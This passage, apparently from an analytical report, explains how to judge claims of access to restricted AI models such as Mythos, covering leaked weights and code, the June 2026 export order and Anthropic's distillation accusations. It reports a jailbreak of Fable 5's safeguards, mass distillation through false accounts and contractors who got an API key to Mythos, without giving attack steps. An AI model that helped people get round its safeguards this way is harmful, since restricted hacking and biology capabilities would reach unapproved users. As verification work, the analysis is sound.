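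Nobody appears to have published such a test, and it could give wrong results. The added security question might change which colours the model picks. Anthropic adjusts its safeguards over time, so a request that triggers them one week may not trigger them the next. Anthropic also planned to give some biology researchers a version of Fable 5 without the biology safeguards, so a test based on a biology question could mistake that version for Mythos. Ideally, someone with approved access would first run the same test on the real Mythos.

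### Hard tasks

Testing the claimant's model on a very difficult new task seems to avoid the need for a reference sample. If the model solves a problem that no public model can, the claimant presumably has something better. Anyone with the right expertise can check the solution.

The method depends on a clear gap between the restricted model and all other models, and the published gaps are often modest. In *Forget the Model. Follow the Workflow*, an article for the security training organisation SANS, O'Connor and Roccia (2026) cite results from ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos succeeded in 157 of 898 cases (17.5%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 120 (13.4%). On ten randomly chosen cases, Mythos would solve about 1.7 on average and GPT-5.5 about 1.3. A tester would need roughly 570 cases to have an 80% chance of telling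 those success rates apart, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

A model's tools can matter as much as the model. O'Connor and Roccia describe researchers who built a system of cooperating agents around an open model of middling ability and found ten previously unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser. Neither O'Connor nor Roccia had used Mythos, so their view that it offers little new is not based on direct experience. But the Chrome result shows that an impressive discovery need not come from a restricted model. A claimant might also have had help from a human expert, or have found the flaw before the test began.

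The tester can reduce these problems by setting a short time limit and giving the best public models the same tools. Even if those models fail repeatedly and the claimant's model succeeds, the result does not prove which model answered, because another company may have an unreleased model that is just as capable.

Evidence based on a model's performance on difficult tasks goes out of date quickly. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released Fable 5 to the public 63 days later. It described Mythos 5 as comparable to the preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. The public could therefore get similar results from Fable on most subjects outside cybersecurity and biology, except during the weeks when the US export order took it offline. A task that would have been convincing evidence of access to the preview in May could have been easy for Fable on the day it launched.

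The tester therefore has to rerun the public models shortly before each check. The tester should judge an old result against the models that were public when the claimant obtained it, which requires evidence of that date. A claimant who published a hash of the solution in April could show in December that they had the solution by April.

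## Can leaked files prove where they came from?

Someone who claims to have a model's weights or a company's source code can share a copy. Several people can then examine and run the same files, compare them with others, and repeat one another's checks months later. A tester can also run the weights on a computer disconnected from the internet, which rules out a relay secretly passing the questions to another company's model. These checks are much better at identifying the files than at showing who took them or when.

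### Testing a set of weights

The quickest check is on size and architecture. A weights file contains named tables of numbers, whose names and dimensions show how many layers the model has and how wide they are. Each parameter usually takes up two bytes, or less if somebody has quantised the model. Meta's four LLaMA models of 2023 had 6.7, 13.0, 32.5 and 65.2 billion parameters, so at two bytes each the full set should take up about 235 gigabytes. Developers of restricted models seldom publish these figures, but an outsider can still reject a crude fake, such as a 14-gigabyte file said to contain Claude Mythos, which would hold only about seven billion parameters at two bytes each.

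A more careful fraudster would rename an open model, perhaps after some extra training. Extra training usually changes each parameter only slightly, whereas the parameters of two separately trained models have almost no resemblance. A tester can therefore compare the files with those of every well-known open model of the same shape. Users did this in 2024 with Reflection 70B, whose online version they suspected of being Claude. They reported that the released files were closer to Meta's Llama 3 than to Llama 3.1, which Matt Shumer had announced as the base model.

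The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, comes as a separate file. A tester can run the same long passages through the suspect tokenizer and the official service and compare the token counts. If the counts differ after allowing for any hidden instructions the service adds, the tokenizer is probably not the one the service uses. Matching counts are weaker evidence, because developers often use one tokenizer for several models.

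The tester then has to get the model running. Random numbers in tables of the right shape would produce gibberish, so fluent answers show that somebody trained the model. A failure is harder to interpret, since a new architecture may need software that the thief didn't take. The tester also needs enough hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece just to hold the parameters.

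If the model runs, the tester can compare its answers statistically with those of the official service. Having the weights makes this comparison more sensitive, because the tester can also use the suspect model's token probabilities.

Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 share an underlying model, so the tester could collect the official answers from Fable. A match with Fable is weak evidence of access to Mythos, but a convincing match from files running on a disconnected computer would be alarming, because no outsider should have the underlying model.

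The developer can make the last check by comparing the files' hash with its own records, which works only if nobody has altered the copy. It may also have marked the copies it gave to customers. For example, it could nudge 40 chosen parameters up or down, in a different pattern for each customer. There are about 1.1 trillion such patterns, so a full match would almost certainly identify whose copy leaked. Quantising the model could obscure very small changes, so a practical mark needs to be larger or repeated. Even a full match doesn't prove that the customer leaked the files, because somebody may have stolen them.

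### LLaMA and miqu

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The Verge spoke to several researchers who had downloaded them and thought they were genuine. One of them, Matthew Di Ferrante, compared the 4chan version with Meta's official one and found that they matched.

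This test was close to ideal because it required neither a judgement about the model's style nor an admission from Meta. Meta said that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and it sent takedown requests to sites that hosted the files. The public still does not know who posted them. Di Ferrante's comparison would be harder to repeat for Mythos, because its approved users receive answers rather than files.

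The second case was harder. In late January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model named "miqu" to Hugging Face, in quantised form only. People who ran it noticed that it used the same prompt format as models from the French company Mistral. They compared its answers and benchmark scores with those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral offered only through its API, and reported striking similarities.

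Miqu's architecture and tokenizer pointed instead to Meta's freely available Llama 2. A sceptic could reasonably have concluded that the model was a hoax made by training Llama 2 on Mistral's answers.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, largely settled where the files came from within days. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had retrained that model from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few customers. The files resembled Llama 2 because they descended from it, so the sceptic would have been right about the resemblance but wrong to conclude that the files weren't Mistral's.

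Mensch's admission is strong evidence, because it was embarrassing and he could check the files against Mistral's own. But he did not say that miqu was the Mistral Medium then on sale. He also did not say how the watermark worked or whether it had identified the employee.

### Dating source code

A tester can't put questions to source code, so they have to rely on its contents. Programmers usually keep code in repositories, which are folders that also record who changed each file and when. Nobody can have made the copy before the date of its newest genuine change. Suppose an active project receives ten changes every working day, and an archive offered in mid-September contains none after 12 May. The archive is missing about 900 changes, so somebody almost certainly copied it in May. The dates alone are not proof, because anyone can enter a false date when recording a change.

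Names of internal projects are weaker evidence. In May 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP offered Mistral code for sale and listed archives including "mistral-inference-private" and "mistral-finetune-internal", according to Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*. Mistral has public repositories called mistral-inference and mistral-finetune, so anyone could have invented those two names by adding a word. Another archive name, "pfizer-rfp-2025", would have been harder to guess. It seems to refer to a request for proposals from the drug company Pfizer, and a reporter could ask Pfizer whether that request existed.

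The tester should also look for overlap with earlier leaks by comparing hashes of every file in the old and new archives. If nearly all the files match and none is more recent than the first leak, the new archive is probably the old one under another title. A large overlap alone does not rule out a second theft, since a new intruder would find many of the same files. Even one authentic file written after the first leak would show that someone had obtained material since then.

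### The Mistral code of May and September 2026

Mistral had certainly suffered an attack in May. Malicious software had spread through TanStack, a widely used set of programming tools, and stolen passwords and access keys from developers' computers. According to Mistral's advisory, *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages*, the attack led to compromised versions of the company's own software packages being published on 11 and 12 May. The investigation found that one developer's device was involved and that Mistral's global infrastructure was not affected.

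TeamPCP claimed much more, asking about $25,000 for 450 repositories totalling some five gigabytes and threatening to release them free if nobody paid. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* describes the contents as code for training, adapting, testing and delivering models. Apostol's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* points out that Mistral's advisory did not verify TeamPCP's claim. None of these accounts describes the files as model weights.

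On 17 September, a new advertisement titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code" appeared on a criminal forum. The next day, Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* that Mistral had denied any intrusion into its systems. By 22 September, Amir (2026) had noted in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that the code on sale looked a lot like the material leaked in May.

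That resemblance would explain how the seller could have genuine Mistral code while Mistral truthfully denied a new break-in. Recycling an old leak works because the files are genuine, and only the date and the story of the theft are false. Anyone who recognises the code may therefore think the denial is dishonest. The seller needs only a copy of the first leak, and can ask a higher price for code that seems recent.

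Code stolen from another victim of the TanStack attack appeared publicly months later, which makes the explanation more likely. On 16 September, the day before the Mistral advertisement, private code from the French security company CrowdSec appeared on a forum. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reports that CrowdSec traced the copying to 22 May and to the account of an employee who had just left. CrowdSec found no trace of the stolen access key in the logs it could check, so it relied on GitHub's support staff to reconstruct the key's history. Somebody had also tried to use a credential from the code on 17 August, which suggests that others had the code a month before it appeared on the forum.

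The September seller's identity is unclear. Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026) reports that Australian police arrested two alleged core members of TeamPCP on 26 August, three weeks before the advertisement. Another member, or someone who had bought or copied the May files, could have posted it.

Nobody appears to have published a file-by-file comparison of the two sets, so the September archive may have contained something newer. Mistral could help settle this by publishing the date of the newest change in the archive, which would reveal none of its code. It is also unclear how much of TeamPCP's original 450-repository claim was true.

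The same mistake can happen without a dishonest seller. In *BreachForums leak was copied on handover day in August*, Paganini (2026) relays a finding by Ransomnews that somebody copied data from the criminal forum BreachForums on 11 August, while a new administrator was taking over, not in a November break-in.

Anyone offering "internal Anthropic code" could likewise reuse the Claude Code source that the company accidentally released in March. Authentic files from that release would not show that a seller had accessed Anthropic's systems, let alone Mythos.

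### Samples chosen by the seller

Sellers normally show only a small part of what they claim to have. An honest seller may hold back the rest because a buyer who already has the files won't pay for them, and because a large sample might contain a mark that reveals whose copy it was, but a dishonest seller may have nothing else to show. A sample can prove that the seller has those particular files, but it is poor evidence about the rest, since any seller would show their best material.

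The reported size of a leak can also mislead. A headline put the CrowdSec leak at 300 repositories. CrowdSec (2026) confirmed the number but explained that more than 130 were already public. A seller can pad an archive with open-source code in the same way, and a sample of that code would be authentic but worthless as evidence of a leak.

A reporter or buyer can get better evidence by choosing the sample:

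1. The seller provides a full list of the files, with a hash of each one.
2. The reporter picks several at random, perhaps by rolling dice.
3. The seller shows those files within a few minutes, and the reporter checks them against the hashes.

A seller who lists 450 repositories but holds only half of them has about a 3% chance of being able to show five chosen at random. If the seller holds a tenth, the chance is about one in 100,000. The hashes stop the seller from writing a file after learning which one the reporter wants, but someone could still have used an AI model to prepare a whole archive of plausible code beforehand. The reporter therefore still has to check the contents against facts the seller could not easily have known.

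With weights, the reporter could ask the seller for 1,000 consecutive numbers from a randomly chosen place in the files. An outsider would learn almost nothing from them, but the developer could compare them with the same place in its own copy. A match would be nearly conclusive, unless someone had already published that part. If the seller had quantised or retrained the model, the numbers would be close but not identical to the originals. This method depends on the developer answering honestly, but nobody has to pass around the whole model.

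### Limits on downloading the files

Testing a complete set of stolen files usually means making another copy. Depending on the country, that could break laws on copyright, trade secrets or stolen data, and a good motive may not be a defence. The files may also contain information about people who have nothing to do with the dispute. CrowdSec at first said that no names had leaked, but a day later it disclosed that the archive contained the email addresses of 83 users and details of 51 potential investors.

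The files can also be dangerous to open. Some older formats for storing weights allow a file to run commands on the computer that loads it, and an archive from a group that spreads malicious software deserves particular suspicion. Using an isolated computer reduces that risk but not the legal one. If a model was restricted for its hacking or biology skills, each extra copy makes it harder to contain, and publicly confirming that the files are real would encourage more people to download them. After taking legal advice, a reporter will therefore usually do better to watch the seller open chosen files or to send a small extract to the developer.

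### Whether a restricted frontier model has leaked

As of early December 2026, no developer is publicly known to have confirmed that a restricted frontier model's weights leaked, and no outsider appears to have published tests establishing such a leak. The closest precedent is LLaMA, which Meta restricted and whose largest version rivalled some of the best models of early 2023, but Meta had already sent the files to outside researchers. Mistral said Miqu was an old model.

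Lazzaroni (2026) reports in *Notion AI* that intruders compromised Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, twice in October, exposing AI models, access keys, billing records and datasets. Fireworks mainly serves open models and versions that customers have adapted, so the exposed models may well have been of these kinds. Their identity has not been publicly established, and the incident needs more investigation.

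The lack of a confirmed leak is only moderately reassuring. The public learned of the LLaMA and miqu leaks because somebody posted the files where anyone could download them. A government or criminal group that stole Mythos's weights would have good reason to keep them private, and nobody outside could then examine them.

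## How much weight does an accusation carry when its evidence is withheld?

Governments and developers can learn of unauthorised access through evidence that nobody else can examine. A government may have an informant or an intercepted message, and a developer has its account records. In 2026, US officials and Anthropic each alleged improper Chinese use of Claude but kept most of their evidence private.

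### The export order of June 2026

Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, researchers at Amazon, one of its largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way to get round Fable's safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and then imposed export controls.

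The order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The reasons for the order are less certain. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

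The news site Semafor published the claim about China on 13 June, in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Albergotti cited one unnamed person, who said the White House had acted partly on suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti acknowledged that it was unclear how the White House had learned of this, which organisation was involved and how it had got in. Nobody outside the government could check the claim without a name, a date or a method.

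David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a different explanation on X that day. He said that a trusted partner had reported a jailbreak in Fable 5, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it, and that the administration had then acted reluctantly. In Axios' *They screwed us*, a source close to Anthropic denied that Amodei had refused. Press accounts of Sacks's post don't mention Chinese access, which would have been a good argument for an unpopular order. The omission is only weak evidence against the suspicion, because Sacks may not have been free to discuss intelligence.

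An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in the talks about the jailbreak and the export controls. If so, officials did not use those talks to ask for help from the company best placed to test the suspicion. Anthropic could have searched its account records if it acted before customers' text was routinely deleted.

### A company that Anthropic had approved

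Other reporters soon found a more ordinary explanation. The White House told Axios it had learned a couple of weeks earlier that Anthropic had made Mythos available to a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the entity was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had already revoked its access.

The Washington Post then reported that Anthropic had shown the administration a list of 111 organisations it planned to add to Project Glasswing, and had later disclosed that about 50 others had already received access. One of them was a South Korean telecom company that officials believed had ties to China. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* connected these details to Semafor's report. Wired identified the company as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*.

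If SK Telecom was the "China-linked group", its access was authorised. Anthropic gave the company access and withdrew it when the White House asked. In that case, the dispute was about whether Anthropic had chosen its partners well, not whether a restricted model had reached unauthorised users.

The identification is probably correct. It fits the model, the timing and the alleged link to China. It is also consistent with Anthropic's statement to Semafor, which covered only the talks about the jailbreak and the order. That statement would still be true if officials had raised SK Telecom earlier. But officials could have meant a different case. Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* quotes Wired as saying that the formal order did not mention the telecom company.

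Little published evidence ties SK Telecom itself to China. Tom's Hardware found that in 2024 it earned about $1.9 million there and employed seven people. It sold its stake of about 6.6% in the state-owned carrier China Unicom in 2009, but still has about $17 million in a joint venture. Its parent, SK Group, has much larger Chinese interests, including in semiconductors. SK Telecom said there was "no basis for considering our company to be linked with China", according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. The joint venture makes that denial too strong, but nothing published supports the claim of "direct ties" to the Communist Party.

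The order would also have been an odd response to an intrusion. It covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but SK Telecom joined before either model came out, so it would have started with Mythos Preview. Constantin reported that some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept the preview after the order, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access. Officials who believed Chinese hackers were using the preview would presumably have wanted to shut it down first.

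### What happened to the two claims

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed some "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In the headline of *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, Zafar (2026) wrote that the department "never explained" the controls. That is a fair description of the formal letter, though Sacks had explained them publicly.

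Lifting the order did not refute the suspicion about China, because Anthropic and the government had been negotiating about the jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to Amazon's report and does not mention Chinese access. The government does not appear to have publicly confirmed or withdrawn the suspicion since.

The jailbreak claim fared better because other people could examine the evidence. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and found that several weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

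Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security. She told the Washington Examiner that the prompts produced output that could help find flaws, as well as test scripts that could be developed into a working demonstration of an attack (*Anthropic export limits ‘partly’ due to suspicions over Chinese access*, 2026). The two sides still disagreed about how serious this was, but they were arguing about the same document. Anthropic trained a new safety filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the order 18 days after imposing it.

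### How a suspicion became a fact

As the story spread, the suspicion of Chinese access began to sound more certain and more specific. Albergotti wrote of "suspicions" in the opening sentence, but later said it was unclear "which organization accessed the model", which implies that one had. The Washington Examiner kept the word "suspicions" and added "if confirmed", but changed Mythos to Mythos 5, a model that had been public for only three days when the order arrived.

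Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, wrote that Semafor had reported a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. In its updated article, Semafor treats the jailbreak and the suspected access as separate. The difference matters because anyone with an ordinary Fable account could have tried the jailbreak, but using Mythos required approval.

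Later versions went further. Heise online's *Anthropic* blamed "fear of China espionage" in its headline, although the article was about SK Telecom. OECD's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, said the government had discovered that a South Korean telecom company "had unauthorized access". This is wrong on the main point, since Anthropic had granted the access. Researchers using the database to count intrusions could easily include one that never happened.

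The language of theft came from another dispute, in which Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies in February of copying Claude through distillation. Neowin covered that accusation under the headline *Anthropic accuses China of 'industrial-scale' attempt to steal Claude's abilities*, which named the country rather than the companies. A reader who remembered both stories might well conclude that China had stolen Mythos, which neither Anthropic nor Semafor's source had alleged.

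### Anthropic's accusations of distillation

Anthropic's distillation claims mostly concern Claude models that are open to the public in other countries. Using them from China breaks the company's rules. Even if every claim is true, the use of public models does not show that anyone reached Mythos. The claims are still useful here because they are detailed accusations based on records that outsiders cannot see.

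The February figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company accused Alibaba in a letter to two US senators, which eWeek reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* relays the September figures from Bloomberg's account of a new Anthropic report.

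| Accusation | Company | False accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Part of a total of about 24,000 | More than 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Hundreds, within the same total | More than 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Part of the same total | More than 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Almost 25,000 | More than 28.8 million, from 22 April to 5 June |
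| September 2026 | Moonshot | 5,380 | More than 23 million, from May to July |

In September, Anthropic also accused Moonshot of secretly passing customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as coming from its Kimi chatbot. Anthropic counted nearly 300,000 such requests in ten days. It said DeepSeek had done something similar, but Free Press Journal gives no count. If the accusation is true, it is a form of model substitution in which customers may have received a better model than the one advertised.

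In the introduction to its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic says that only one of the report's misuse cases, a case of distillation, involved "Claude Fable or Mythos-class models". That wording covers both the public Fable and the restricted Mythos, so it does not by itself show that anyone distilled Mythos.

### From accounts to a named company

Anthropic had to show that thousands of accounts were working together, and then that a particular company controlled them. Individual accounts may not have looked suspicious. Alibaba's alleged total, for example, works out at about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic therefore relied on similarities between accounts, which in DeepSeek's case included identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

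Anthropic named the companies based on network addresses, the technical details attached to requests, and in some cases information from other businesses. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's published product plans. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

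A link to named staff would be strong evidence of who was using Claude. The rapid switch to a new model is much weaker evidence, since ordinary customers are also keen to try new releases.

Knowing who used Claude does not show what they used it for. They might have been writing code, as other relay customers do. 500 engineers exchanging 300 messages each with Claude would account for DeepSeek's whole February total. Anthropic's better evidence of distillation is the content of the requests. It said that DeepSeek had prompted Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade other answers against a marking scheme, which are unusual requests for a programmer but useful for training a model.

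The totals are harder to assess. Anthropic described one relay network that used more than 20,000 false accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic did not explain how it separated the two when counting. If it attributed every request from a shared account to one laboratory, its figures could be far too high even if it named the right company.

Anthropic wrote in February that it was publishing its findings to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it published only totals, descriptions and one sample prompt, which it said approximated the real ones. It shared technical indicators privately with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Those recipients could have checked some of the claims, but Anthropic did not name any recipient that had.

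Some support comes from outside the company. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. OpenAI presumably based this on its own records, but it too competes with DeepSeek, so it is not a disinterested source.

### The replies

When TechInformed reported the February accusation, none of the three accused companies had responded publicly. Free Press Journal quotes no reply to the September claims. Alibaba's statement that a claim had "no basis in fact or law" was about the US government's decision to call it a Chinese military company, as eWeek makes clear, though it is easy to mistake for a denial of distillation.

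An accused company's silence is only weak evidence of guilt, because an innocent company would struggle to disprove an accusation about accounts nobody had identified to it, and might expect American readers to disbelieve it anyway. But Moonshot could answer the September claim by letting an outside auditor inspect how its servers handled Kimi requests.

Much of the public criticism accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that critics pointed to accusations that Anthropic had overreached in collecting its own training data. The company had also agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books. This may affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but it has no bearing on whether the three companies used false accounts.

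### Secrecy and self-interest

Accusers can have good reasons to withhold evidence. If Anthropic published the details that exposed Moonshot's staff, any company doing the same thing would remove those details from its next requests. A government that reveals an intercepted message may lose the source. Publishing evidence can also violate other people's privacy. Anthropic said the requests DeepSeek forwarded included working passwords for a Russian government database.

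The same secrecy can hide a mistake or an exaggeration, and every accuser here had something to gain. Anthropic supports US controls on chip exports, and argued in a February post that Chinese laboratories' progress did not show the controls had failed, because it depended partly on copying American models. It sent the letter about Alibaba before a Senate hearing on AI. The administration needed to justify withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people, and was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts.

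Gizmodo noted a further conflict of interest. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Washington Post, whose story drew attention away from Amazon's warning and towards Anthropic's choice of partners. The conflict matters less because a source close to Anthropic separately confirmed to Axios that Anthropic had granted and then revoked a telecom company's access.

What an accuser would lose by being wrong is a better guide to an accusation's weight than the accuser's interests, which don't make the accusation false. Anthropic accused named companies under its own name, published figures, and gave technical indicators to businesses that could contradict it. Semafor's source stayed anonymous and named no organisation, so the source would have lost little publicly by being wrong.

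Anthropic's accusations therefore deserve considerably more belief than the suspicion that a Chinese group reached Mythos without permission. People at the named companies probably used Claude heavily through false accounts, and it is plausible that much of this use was distillation, but the exact totals remain unverified. The Mythos suspicion has no published evidence and a probable innocent explanation in SK Telecom.

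### What the accusers could release

The government could have revealed much more on 13 June without exposing a source. It could have said which model the suspicion concerned, roughly when the access took place, and whether Anthropic had approved the user. Those facts would have distinguished a dispute over SK Telecom from an intrusion. Officials could also have told Anthropic in confidence which account or organisation they suspected, and said publicly when they lifted the order whether they still held the suspicion.

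Anthropic could safely publish some old prompts from accounts it has closed, after removing other people's private information. The senders already know what they wrote, so the prompts alone would reveal little about how Anthropic detected the senders. It could also publish daily totals for each model, which would show whether anyone had used Mythos.

An independent auditor could check the attributions without publishing the method. The auditor might examine 100 accounts chosen at random from the 25,000 attributed to Alibaba. If 95 had convincing links to the company, the share among all 25,000 would probably be between 89% and 98%. Anthropic should mix in some ordinary customers' accounts without telling the auditor which they are. If the auditor linked many of those to Alibaba as well, the method would be unreliable.

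The claim that Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests would have been especially easy to test while the alleged forwarding was happening. An independent tester could have sent challenge prompts through Kimi and asked Anthropic to search for them. If Moonshot was forwarding one request in 100 at random, 300 prompts would have given about a 95% chance of at least one reaching Claude. A matching answer in Anthropic's records would have been excellent evidence of forwarding, and the test would not have revealed how Anthropic first noticed the accounts.

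Anthropic would have had to leave the accounts open during the test. At the reported rate, two extra days would have let Moonshot forward about 60,000 more requests, a small number compared with the 23 million exchanges already alleged.

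## How much weight does a developer's denial carry?

Developers, too, rely on evidence that nobody else can see when they respond to a claim that someone has gained unauthorised access to one of their models. They usually respond in only a sentence or two. Anyone checking the claim has to compare the response with each part of the allegation, because a company can reply truthfully and still avoid the part that matters.

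### Anthropic's replies in April

In April 2026, Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" to Mythos Preview through a vendor environment. VKTR quotes the same sentence from a reply to TechCrunch, so it was evidently a prepared statement. According to The Next Web, Anthropic also said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the vendor environment.

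In this reply, Anthropic neither conceded nor disputed that outsiders had used the model. It mentioned the vendor environment only when describing what the report claimed. It came closest to a denial when discussing its own core systems, which Bloomberg's source had not claimed to have broken into.

Hackread noted that Anthropic had not named the vendor or described the full scope of the access. SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*, a summary of Hackread's article, changed "no evidence" that Anthropic systems were affected into a flat assertion that none were, and attributed it to the company's spokesperson. A reader who saw only the summary would think Anthropic had claimed much more than it had.

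Within a week, Anthropic then reported that it had revoked the access, which conceded the main claim. It also reported "no other access control concerns", according to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's bulletin of 28 April.

| What Bloomberg's source claimed | Anthropic's known position by 28 April |
|---|---|
| People without approval used Mythos Preview | Conceded, since it said it had revoked the access |
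| They got in through a contractor | Not disputed |
| They had used the model regularly since 7 April | Not addressed |
| They located it partly from data stolen from Mercor | Not addressed |
| They could use other unreleased models | Not addressed directly, though "no other access control concerns" may have been a denial |
| They did nothing harmful | Not addressed |

### The account published later

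Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, seems to give a fuller account. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an outside tip in April led Anthropic to discover that a small number of contract workers at data-labelling companies had exploited a security flaw to get an API key. The key let them reach models that their jobs did not involve, including Mythos Preview, and this access remained possible for several weeks.

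This is probably the case Bloomberg reported. The month, the model, the small number of people and the contractors' involvement all match. Bloomberg's source described a contractor's permission and a guess about the model's location, not a flaw that gave out an API key, but both accounts could describe the same route. If there were two cases, Anthropic either had not confirmed the other one by 28 April or gave California an incomplete answer.

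If the later account describes the same case, it fills some of the gaps in the table. It supports the claim that the access lasted for weeks. It also gives some support to the claim about other models, because the contractors used more than one, though the others may already have been released. It doesn't establish what the contractors asked Mythos to do.

The Next Web's later account places the flaw on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers, which Anthropic calls "our human feedback platforms". Anthropic's April statement about its "core systems" could still be literally true if the company doesn't count those platforms among them. But readers who took the statement to mean that the whole problem lay with a vendor may have been wrong.

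Anthropic admitted that its first risk report, in February, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. The correction followed a different problem on the platforms, the missing bioweapon filters mentioned in The Next Web's headline. It shows that a company can sincerely report knowing of no problem because it has not looked in the right place.

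### What common replies commit a company to

Companies answer most claims with one of a few stock phrases.

| Reply | What the company accepts or asserts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "We are investigating a report" | Somebody has made a claim, and staff are looking into it | Whether any of it is true |
| "No evidence that our systems are affected" | Staff have found nothing so far | How thoroughly they looked, and whether outsiders used the model through someone else's account |
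| "Limited to a vendor environment" | Something happened, and the company knows how far it spread | How long it lasted and what the users did |
| "Access revoked" | Somebody had access, and the company has closed at least one route | How many people used it, what they kept and whether other routes exist |
| "Not a new breach" | Any theft happened earlier | How much the thieves took then |
| No reply | Nothing | Everything |

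A company that says it is investigating has told outsiders almost nothing about whether the claim is true, because almost any company would say this about a serious claim, whether it suspected a hoax or already knew the access was real.

Companies often use "no evidence" honestly in the first days, when they can't yet rule anything out. The phrase carries more weight as time passes, if the company says it has kept looking. It is still a poor answer to a claim that someone has used a restricted model, because a person who borrows an approved user's password can send requests to Mythos while Anthropic's systems work as designed.

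A developer's statement that a reported leak is "not a new breach" can be true and important. Mistral's denial of a new breach in September 2026 is plausible because the code on offer closely resembled the material from May. But a developer that says this should also identify the earlier incident and say how much it exposed, or readers may think nothing was stolen.

A company's silence is harder to interpret than a denial. Anthropic did not immediately respond to Fortune on 23 April, but it had already given Bloomberg a statement, and reporters may allow only a few hours for a reply. Silence on one question means more if the company answers the questions around it. In June, for example, Anthropic said that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in certain talks. That statement does not deny that such access occurred.

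### Two claims from 2025

On 6 February 2025, someone using the name "emirking" wrote on the criminal forum BreachForums that they had access codes for more than 20 million OpenAI accounts. The next day, Malwarebytes' *20 million OpenAI accounts offered for sale* (2025) suggested, based on the wording, that the codes were for bypassing OpenAI's sign-in system, which would have been a serious failure on OpenAI's part.

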